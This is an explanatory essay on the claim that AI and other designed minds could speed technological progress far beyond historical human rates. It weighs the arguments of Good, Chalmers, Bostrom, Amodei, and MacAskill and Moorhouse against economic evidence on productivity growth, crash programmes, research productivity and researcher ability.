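# Designed minds and the claim that they could speed technological progress beyond anything humans have achieved

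## What the claim says and where it comes from

A designed mind is a thinking system whose abilities its makers chose or trained for a purpose. Today that means artificial intelligence (AI), though people have also proposed running copies of human brains on computers and engineering better brains from living tissue. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for more than sixty years, and the heads of AI companies more recently, that such minds could advance technology much faster than people ever have, once they are good enough at research. Many of them add that this would end disease, ageing and material scarcity.

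The argument starts from evolution. Human brains evolved because they helped their owners survive and have children, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were also the best possible instruments for physics or drug design. Nobody knows how much better a mind could be. The upper limit is an ideal mind, one as good at research as physics and computation allow. This is a theoretical limit used in arguments, and nobody has built such a mind.

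In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Human minds are not the best possible researchers.
2. People can build better ones.
3. Whoever has built one can copy it many times and run the copies faster than a brain runs.
4. The world's research effort then multiplies.
5. Technology advances faster than its peak human rate, meaning the fastest progress that people have sustained without designed minds.
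6. Disease, ageing and material scarcity end.

"Research effort" here means the total work going into discovery, measured in skilled human researchers. A million copies of a mind as able as a good scientist, each working ten times as fast, would count as ten million researchers, as long as they don't all do the same work.

These steps belong to different subjects. Whether anyone can build a better researcher, copy it and speed it up is mostly an engineering question. How much faster technology advances when research effort multiplies is a question for economists. Disease and ageing fall under biology, while scarcity is an economic problem that also depends on mines, power stations and factories. Expertise in one subject carries over badly to the others, which may partly explain why well-informed people disagree so much about the whole claim.

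Each step can also fail while the others hold. A superb artificial researcher might cost so much to run that the world could afford only a few thousand of them. Research effort might grow a thousandfold and mostly pile up behind slow experiments. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* makes a general argument of this sort: the main function of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it, and exponential growth in cognitive power need not bring matching growth in what it achieves. Or technology as a whole might race ahead, in software and materials say, and leave ageing roughly where it is. Someone who gave each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would end up at about 26 per cent for the whole chain. (That is a little harsh on the argument, since a world that had got rid of half its diseases would hardly count as a failure.)

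Kevin Kelly, a sceptic who writes at The Technium, similarly identified five assumptions behind the idea of superhuman AI and thought none of them had any evidence behind it. One was that intelligence can expand without limit. The six steps above depend on a weaker assumption that is much easier to believe, namely that intelligence can exceed the human level by enough to make a large difference to research.

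### Where the steps come from

The last step of the claim is the oldest. In a history of hopes for human enhancement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who asked whether the human lifespan might keep lengthening without a specific limit. Bostrom also cites the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1923 predicted a wealthier society with abundant clean energy, in which genetics would make people healthier and smarter. Both men expected human scientists to make these advances.

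I. J. Good was a statistician who had served in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, he expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better machine. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He named the extermination of the human race as the other possible outcome.

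In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this proviso when they quote the sentence.

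Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge (1993) quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good's guess about the machinery was more accurate. Good expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. But Good also believed that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and the builders of these networks mostly succeeded without that understanding, by training the networks on enormous amounts of data.

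In a 1987 essay on the limits of artificial intelligence, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz argued that if people could create artificial intelligences at all, early successes might quickly lead to machines that explored scientific and engineering alternatives far faster than humans can.

Speed has an argument of its own, and it is easy to run it together with Good's. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the two, crediting the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

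2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the designers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the four-year mark. On paper, their speed becomes infinite at four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but thinks the reasoning still gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond human speed, since human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limit.

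The weak point is the premise that a doubling requires nothing but two years of thought. If each new generation of chips also takes a year to manufacture, however fast its designers think, doublings can never come more often than once a year. Growth would still be very fast, but it would be ordinary exponential growth and would not become infinite after four years.

Chalmers says that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. A mind could become a thousand times faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. He also mentions Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion" in the number of artificial researchers. Research effort can therefore multiply through better minds, faster minds or more minds, and each of these possibilities needs its own argument.

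Chalmers also put Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. "Soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate effort at prevention. The argument concludes only that superintelligence will exist. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits, and the end of the human race among the potential dangers, but none of these follows from the premises.

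The best-known statement of the first step is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that humans are probably not the smartest possible biological species and are better thought of as the stupidest one capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they started one as soon as they were barely able to. This evolutionary reasoning is plausible, but it is not a measurement. It gives reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how much better a more intelligent species would be at, say, finding a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

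Muehlhauser (2012) makes the strongest version of the last step in *Engineering Utopia*, arguing that pain, ageing and death result from human biology and our ignorance of how to change it, not from the laws of physics. Muehlhauser points to a jellyfish that does not age to show that ageing is not universal. Poverty would end too, because machines that assemble things atom by atom could make food and housing as abundant as air. On this view, the limits people now face come from their intelligence and the resources it lets them use, so more intelligence removes those limits.

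The argument depends heavily on the steps from "physics does not forbid it" to "a clever enough mind could do it", and then to "could do it soon". Physics probably does not forbid a solution to ageing. It also did not forbid flight to the Moon in the year 1000, when no one could have made the trip soon. The older literature mostly doesn't explain what would happen between a technology being possible and someone achieving it. The two best-known recent versions of the claim try to explain this.

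### Two modern versions

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the leading AI systems. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set out what "powerful AI" would have to be:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming, engineering and writing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
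- It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it through alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as human colleagues do.

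Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for short. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, repeats the definition word for word and gives the imagined country 50 million inhabitants.

A machine that fits this description already satisfies the first three steps of the argument. Amodei sets aside when, or whether, anyone will build it, and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. Amodei rejects the idea that intelligence would build on itself, solve everything at once and change the world within days, arguing that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. Amodei finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or social factors set the pace, and claims to be able to think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much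 faster progress.

The remaining question is one of degree, and Amodei borrows a tool from economics to ask it. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots help little once the planes run out. Similarly, one can ask how much faster each task goes when a more capable mind does it and everything else stays the same. Amodei calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. Some economists have taken up the phrase, and Jones opens a 2026 paper on AI with the passage. After listing things that limit what intelligence can do, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei thinks a hundred years of progress in one year is very unlikely.

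This is an informed guess by Amodei, who used to work in biology and now sells AI. He concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of their products.

The other version covers technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring "a century in a decade", as much technological progress in ten years as past rates would bring in a hundred. Their reason is that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. To illustrate the pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They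 think such progress could greatly extend healthy life and give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, but most of their paper is about the dangers of having so little time to make decisions.

A century of progress is hard to measure by listing inventions. Economists usually measure the level of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a country has the same workers, machines and buildings as last year and produces 2 per cent more, its TFP has risen by 2 per cent. Suppose TFP normally grows by 1 per cent a year. Over a century it would multiply by 2.7. To grow as much in a decade, it would have to rise by about 10.5 per cent a year. TFP is a poor measure of the medical half of the promise, because a treatment that gave retired people ten more healthy years would barely raise it.

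The two versions differ in what they imply for medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be largest where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive. Drug development is one of their two examples of a slow field. Amodei, by contrast, expects medicine to advance about ten times faster. Both views could be right, since a field can lag behind mathematics and still move ten times faster than before. But accepting that technology in general could advance a century in a decade doesn't commit someone to expecting the same of medicine.

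### Three routes, and why the debate is about AI

The claim does not depend on what a designed mind is made of. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. He left open whether it would be a computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. His 2014 book begins with the different paths to superintelligence, as Brundage (2015) notes in a review.

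The three main routes are AI, brain emulation and biological enhancement. Brain emulation means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Biological enhancement uses genetics, drugs or engineered tissue.

Emulation has been most useful as an argument. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate any machine in enough detail, so human-level AI must be possible even if every other approach fails. As a practical plan, emulation has fallen behind. In 2012 Muehlhauser still listed emulations alongside AI as future researchers. Amodei thinks emulation is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects it to take longer than five to ten years even with help from powerful AI. On that view, emulation would result from faster research rather than cause it. The problem with biological enhancement is that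 a child with better genes still needs twenty years or more to become a scientist, and nobody can copy that scientist.

AI has neither handicap, and it already exists. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some very strong engineers were handing over almost all their coding to AI. As of December 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Researchers in both fields can do nearly all their work on a computer, unlike researchers who test drugs on mice.

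## How fast technology has advanced at its fastest

The claim is that designed minds would advance technology faster than humans ever have, but how fast humans have advanced it depends on what one counts. A rich country that has to invent new technology advances slowly compared with a poor country that can copy from abroad. Both are slow compared with a single project that has a huge budget and a deadline.

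### Economies at the frontier

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over the whole period. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during those years, yet none of them changed the long-run growth rate, a puzzle discussed in a summary of the paper on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Jones suggests that these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next to do so.

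Income per person also rises when workers get more machines or more schooling, so TFP is a better guide to technology. Its growth has been less steady than that of income per person. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, put American TFP growth at 1.86 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, and cite official figures that imply 1.98 per cent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 per cent from 1960 to 1973. The period from 1960 to 1973 is the best candidate for the fastest progress humans have made in an economy that couldn't simply copy technology from elsewhere. British TFP growth never exceeded 0.8 per cent a year during or after the Industrial Revolution.

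Economic historians disagree about when technology advanced fastest. Field's *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) argues for 1929 to 1941. Bakker and colleagues estimate slower technological progress in those years because they attribute more of the growth to better-educated workers. But the estimates differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and none of these historians thinks that the American economy ever sustained technological progress of 4 or 5 per cent a year.

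The size of "a century of progress" depends much more on the period chosen. Robert Gordon, another historian of American growth, estimates that TFP grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.64 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Over a hundred years, the faster rate would multiply TFP by 6.5 and the slower rate by about 1.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes 1.25 per cent, which multiplies it by about 3.5. TFP would have to grow by 13 per cent a year, six times the American peak, to increase that much in ten years. At the peak rate, the same growth would take 57 years.

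Before industrialisation progress was so slow that economists have to infer it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used world population as a stand-in. The reasoning comes from Thomas Malthus: when a farming society learned to grow more food, the extra food went into feeding more people, and the average person stayed about as poor as before. Population therefore rose only as fast as technology allowed. Kremer's figures show it growing by about 0.0003 per cent a year in the early Stone Age, 0.04 per cent in the first thousand years AD and 0.45 per cent in the late eighteenth century. (The stand-in fails for the twentieth century, when incomes rose and birth rates eventually fell.)

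In Kremer's model, technology's growth rate equals population's growth rate multiplied by land's share of output. If land's share is a third, which Kremer considers generous, technology grows a third as fast as population. On that assumption, technology improved by about 0.015 per cent a year in the first millennium, and progress that now takes one year took about 85. The population estimates are rough, but only an enormous error in them would change the conclusion that technology advanced much more slowly then.

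England has better records. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by 2 per cent per decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent per decade between 1810 and 1860. American productivity growth peaked at 24 per cent per decade, and a century of progress in a decade would require growth of about 250 per cent.

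The rate of progress has risen more than tenfold before, which is evidence that the present rate is not fixed. But that rise took more than a century and a half, and in the United States the rate has since fallen.

### Countries that copy

The fastest growth of whole economies has happened in countries that were catching up. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) found that abnormally fast growth rarely persists. Growth rates across countries have averaged 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. China was the great exception, as its spurt had by 2014 lasted three times as long as a typical one and was the longest on record, according to a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper. Pritchett and Summers doubted forecasts that China would keep growing by as much as 9 per cent a year.

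Thirty years of 9 per cent growth multiplies income by thirteen. At the American rate this takes about 130 years, so a country growing at 9 per cent achieves more than four years of frontier growth each year. It can grow this fast because others have already invented the power stations, machine tools and container ports, and learned which designs fail.

China's catch-up growth involved hardly any technology that was new to the world, so it isn't the kind of progress that designed minds would have to beat. But it still shows what happens after an invention exists. China had a huge stock of proven technology to draw on, and its economy absorbed it over decades. If AI produced a century of inventions in a decade, the world's firms and workers would have to adopt untested technology faster than China adopted proven technology. Perhaps robots and AI managers could do that, but no country has come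 close.

### Crash programmes

Single projects have moved much faster than any economy. The dates and costs below for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Those for the vaccines come from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by GAO, the US government's auditor.

| Project | Start | Result | Time | Cost to the US government |
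|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | January 1942: Roosevelt gives tentative approval | July 1945: first test | 3½ years | $22 billion (2008 dollars) |
| Moon landing | 1961: Congress decides to fund it | July 1969: Apollo 11 lands | 8 years | $98 billion (2008 dollars) |
| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020: research begins | December 2020: first injections after authorisation | 11 months | $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 |

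Money mattered in all three. The bomb and the Moon programme each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in their most expensive year. The bomb cost about fifteen times its original estimate, and congressional leaders kept funding it while knowing almost nothing about it.

The bomb's managers didn't know which fuel they could make in quantity, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State at the same time. They also started with the basic science in place, since physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Similarly, the Soviet Union had already put a man into space when Congress voted to pay for Apollo, so NASA was extending a technology that worked.

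Spending alone has worked less well. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the United States spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, more than it had spent on Apollo, but most observers consider the results less impressive. The Congressional Research Service points to differences in the goals. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing each had one clear aim and one customer, the government, which didn't need the product to be cheap. New energy technology had to be clean, varied and good enough for private firms to buy. Technology meant to end material scarcity would also have to be commercially viable, because house-building robots can't relieve poverty if they are too expensive to use widely.

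The COVID-19 vaccines are the most useful case for judging a tenfold speed-up, because a vaccine normally takes "approximately 10 years or longer" to develop, according to GAO. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme, backed six candidates based on three technologies, two of which had never been used in a licensed vaccine. Companies combined or overlapped trial phases usually run one after another. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, or reused data from other vaccines built the same way. They started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government carried much of the financial risk.

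Regulators also applied looser rules, issuing emergency authorisations after a median of two months of follow-up in trials, whereas a normal application typically includes at least six. Both vaccines authorised in December were about 95 per cent effective. Manufacturing lagged behind, with the companies releasing 64 million doses by the end of January 2021 against a goal of 300 million.

That speed came from doing things at the same time and paying for the ones that failed, and very little of it came from anyone thinking faster. This helps the case for designed minds in one way, since it shows that a tenfold speed-up is possible even in a field full of slow experiments. But governments can't treat everything as an emergency. Twenty-five programmes the size of Apollo at its peak would take a tenth of GDP and compete for the same engineers. Designed minds could relieve the shortage of engineers,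 but not shortages of other resources.

### More researchers, no more growth

Computer chips are the best example of a technology that advanced quickly for decades. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 35 per cent a year for half a century, doubling roughly every two years. From 1971 to 2014, it increased about 400,000-fold. No government crash programme ran for that long. The industry kept up the pace by employing more and more people to improve chips.

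*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping chip density doubling about every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is an "effective" number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by this number, has fallen by about 7 per cent a year in chips.

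The same pattern holds for crops. Yields of major American crops rose steadily by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole American economy, the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not risen. This is the most important fact in this part of the debate, because the case for designed minds rests on multiplying research effort.

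It is easy to misread, though. Falling research productivity doesn't mean that scientists achieve less in absolute terms. A 35 per cent improvement to a 2014 chip adds about 400,000 times as many transistors as a 35 per cent improvement to a 1971 chip, and 18 times as many researchers deliver it. The finding concerns percentage growth: each further per cent costs more research than the one before. Nor does it show that the extra researchers were useless, since growth might have collapsed without them. (Economists have fitted an equation to these data that tries to separate the two effects, and forecasts of AI-driven growth lean heavily on it.)

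Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. The usual explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Another possible explanation is that researchers are as inventive as ever, but something keeps their inventions from benefiting the economy as much as they used to.

The best evidence for the alternative comes from patents. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patenting of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and that relationship held fairly steady. But the growth firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

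*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, addresses the worry that firms now patent trivial things by counting breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. By this measure, firms produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. The article attributes the problem to markets, where productive firms no longer take customers from unproductive ones as readily as they used to, so good ideas spread less. Why that happened is unclear, but market power, regulation and poor financing are possible causes.

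Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, however, because firms can file more of them for legal reasons without inventing more. The patent records also begin in the 1970s, at least forty years after research effort started to rise. Sluggish markets are also a poor explanation for chips, because transistor density is a physical quantity and buyers have rarely hesitated to buy denser chips. Most likely, improvements within a given technology do get harder, and weaker competition has added to the economy-wide slowdown since the 1970s.

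EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that a large supply of artificial researchers is the remedy if scarce ideas are the whole problem. But many of the new inventions would go unused if markets are a large part of it.

### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of progress compressed into ten years, which gives a better sense than growth rates do of what living through a tenfold speed-up would be like. The Moon landing would come in 1929, and quantum theory, penicillin, the structure of DNA, the contraceptive pill, the digital computer and the internet would all arrive within those ten years. The number of transistors on a chip would multiply a millionfold in four years, doubling about every ten weeks.

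Governments would have to act faster to keep up. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

The speed-up would be difficult because people would still think, learn and hold elections at the old pace. If everything sped up together, nobody would notice. To illustrate this difficulty, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

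The exercise illustrates the claim and shows how demanding it is, but gives no evidence for it. The vaccine project went about ten times faster than normal for one year, with governments paying for the failures. To make a century of progress in a decade, technology as a whole would have to average that pace for ten years.

### What TFP misses

Such a decade might not show up in the economic statistics, because economists can't observe TFP directly. They subtract the combined growth in labour and capital from the growth in output and call what remains TFP, so any mistake in measuring labour or capital also distorts TFP. For the years 1899 to 1941, the older standard estimate of TFP growth was 1.7 per cent a year. Bakker and colleagues got 1.3 per cent, largely by giving more credit to workers' education. Their revision removed about a quarter of the apparent technological progress, although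 the inventions were the same. TFP also includes things that few people would call technology, such as better management or workers moving to more efficient firms.

New goods cause a different problem. Angus Maddison's estimates of world income since 1820, as DeLong (1998) describes them, express every year's output in dollars of 1990 purchasing power. This works tolerably for wheat and cloth, but nobody in 1820 could buy an antibiotic at any price, and a comparison based on what people did buy has no good way to value that difference. The figures also mostly omit free services and cleaner air.

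TFP barely reflects better health either, and that is its largest omission for this debate. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect AI has on measured growth.

Each industry counts towards total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to its share of the economy. Software spending makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so if software productivity doubled every year, it would add at most 2 percentage points to annual TFP growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so fast fields could deliver a century of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still. On their own baseline, that would take 13 percentage points of annual TFP growth, far more than software alone would add at that pace.

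## What a designed mind could do better, and what that is worth in research

The vaccine makers of 2020 went about ten times faster than usual with ordinary human minds, whereas designed minds would change the researchers themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three forms of possible improvement. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that no chimpanzee can.

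The forms are not interchangeable. In the guide's example, someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one person would. In general, a fast mind can do whatever a comparable crowd can, and the crowd also loses time to communication. A crowd's one advantage is that its members know different things and approach problems differently.

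### Where machines beat brains

Speed is the most familiar advantage. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs at a few billion cycles a second, and Bostrom puts the ratio at ten million. Machines don't think ten million times faster than people, though, because a large neural network does an enormous amount of arithmetic for every word it produces. Amodei based his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person takes around two minutes to read a page and perhaps half an hour to write a decent one, so the estimate seems fair. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and up to 2024 these effects roughly cancelled out.

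Machines can also carry out much longer chains of steps. Neurons are slow, so a brain can perform at most about a hundred steps in sequence in half a second, though it makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. People can reason for longer, but they get tired and lose track. A computer can perform billions of steps a second, each depending on the last.

Even a small error rate makes long chains unreliable. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a chain of a thousand steps comes out right only 37 per cent of the time, unless the mind catches its own mistakes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's figure of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. In November METR reported up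 to 27 hours for the best public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a serious research project takes a person months or years. But METR found that the task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, which may not last, it would reach a working year in less than two years.

A designed mind could also be much larger than a human brain. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as a town. The computers that train today's leading models already fill whole buildings. Signals travel about two million times faster between a machine's components than between neurons, so a machine could be two million times as wide as a brain, or some 300 kilometres across, before signals took longer to cross it than to cross a brain.

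Copying is the advantage AI systems have most completely today. A scientist's skills are lost when the scientist dies, but a trained AI model is a set of numbers that its developer can copy to another machine in minutes with every skill intact. Amodei expected computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 to run the millions of copies he describes. But copies don't automatically share what they learn on the job. A copy has to write the lesson down for the others, or the developer has to train the lesson into the next version.

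Developers can edit a model, test the result and go back to the old version if the new one is worse, which nobody can do with a brain. AI companies constantly revise models this way, but mostly through more training, because they don't currently understand the networks well enough to directly improve a model's ability at chemistry, for example, without affecting its other abilities.

Copies can also share goals. Human research loses a good deal of effort to rivalry, as laboratories hide results from competitors and argue over credit. Copies of one model start out with the same dispositions, and Bostrom expects that some kinds of AI could share memories. But copies would also share faults, so if one tends to overlook a certain kind of error, another is a poor choice to check its work.

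The last advantage is breadth. Leading models train on more than ten trillion words, and a person reading eight hours a day would need over 200,000 years to read that much. No human biologist also knows the literature of materials science, statistics and organic chemistry. Breadth should help most with discoveries that depend on connecting facts from different fields, although a model that has read both facts may not notice the connection.

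Nearly all of these advantages would let a designed mind think faster or do more thinking, but none guarantees that it would think better. Quality superintelligence remains the least certain of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and the hardest to measure, since nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten.

### From copies to researchers

Numbers and speed are easier to turn into research effort. Take a million copies of an AI that can do a researcher's job, each working at 50 times human speed:

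1,000,000 × 50 = 50 million researchers.

Roughly ten million people work in research worldwide, so adding the equivalent of 50 million researchers would increase total research effort sixfold. The result depends heavily on the number of copies and their speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would only double research effort, while five million copies at 100 times human speed would multiply it by about 50. Both cases fit Amodei's description of powerful AI.

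The estimate may be too low because it leaves out working hours. If the copies do 50 times as much per hour as people, and work all 168 hours of the week while people work 40, a million copies do as much work as 210 million researchers.

The calculation also assumes that a copy is exactly as good as a human researcher, which could be wrong in either direction. An AI might be excellent at analysis but poor at choosing problems, and it cannot physically prepare a sample. Or it might be far better than the average scientist, in which case the calculation is of little use, because there is no agreed way to decide how many ordinary physicists equal one Einstein.

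Duplication is a bigger problem. Copies of one model start out identical, so if they all receive the same problem, many will try the same thing. Human researchers vary more because they have had different teachers and have different hunches. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving copies different instructions or, as Amodei suggests, by training groups of them for particular tasks. But nobody knows how much variety this would produce, or how many of the 50 million would be repeating work that another copy had already done.

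The copies would also have to keep up with each other's results. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argued that human scientists already fail at this because people in a field can read only so many papers, so most of what additional scientists produce goes unnoticed. AI could do much better. At two seconds a page, a single copy could read almost 800,000 twenty-page papers in a year.

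Finally, whether designed minds would multiply research effort depends partly on the price of computing. Suppose that a copy costs $1,000 an hour to run and does 50 hours of research in that time. Each hour of research then costs $20, which is cheaper than employing a scientist. But running a million copies all year would cost nearly $9 trillion, about three times what the world spends on research and development. At $10 an hour, the bill would be $88 billion, which a few large companies could cover together. Improving the quality, speed or number of copies also uses chips that could have improved the others, because a larger model costs more to run and a model that thinks for longer about each problem gets through fewer problems.

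### Whether ability buys discoveries

Even if every copy were brilliant, the gain would depend on how much brilliance adds to research. Nobody can test this with superhuman minds, but economists have studied what happens when unusually able people enter or leave a field.

The most direct evidence on ability comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which high-school students solve six problems for up to 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, comparing participants from the same country and year. Each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A typical gap between participants, 11 points (one standard deviation), therefore corresponds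 to about a third more publications and 60 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

These are large differences for a group in which everyone was already among the best young mathematicians in their country. The gap was even larger for the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win it as people with doctorates from the ten best departments. That figure is uncertain because it rests on 145 gold medallists, and only about nine participants, with or without a gold medal, won the prize.

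A high score may also help a career directly, by boosting confidence or helping someone get into a better university. Ability alone was not enough, since participants from low-income countries published 34 per cent less than those from rich countries with the same score and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why, but weaker universities and better-paid work outside mathematics are likely reasons. The gap could be wider in sciences that depend on laboratories, because mathematics needs hardly any equipment.

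Another way to measure what able researchers contribute is to see how their collaborators' output changes when they die. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, and compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had not died. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The average star had 47 co-authors, so the loss amounts to the work of roughly two to four scientists, in addition to the star's own.

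Co-authors' output fell more when they and the star had worked on similar topics, but it fell no further when the star had been well connected at the main funding agency. This suggests that the main loss was a source of ideas rather than a patron.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, used a larger sample of 452 stars and looked at everyone publishing in their fields. After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the field's papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They had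 apparently stayed out before because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. The stars didn't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals.

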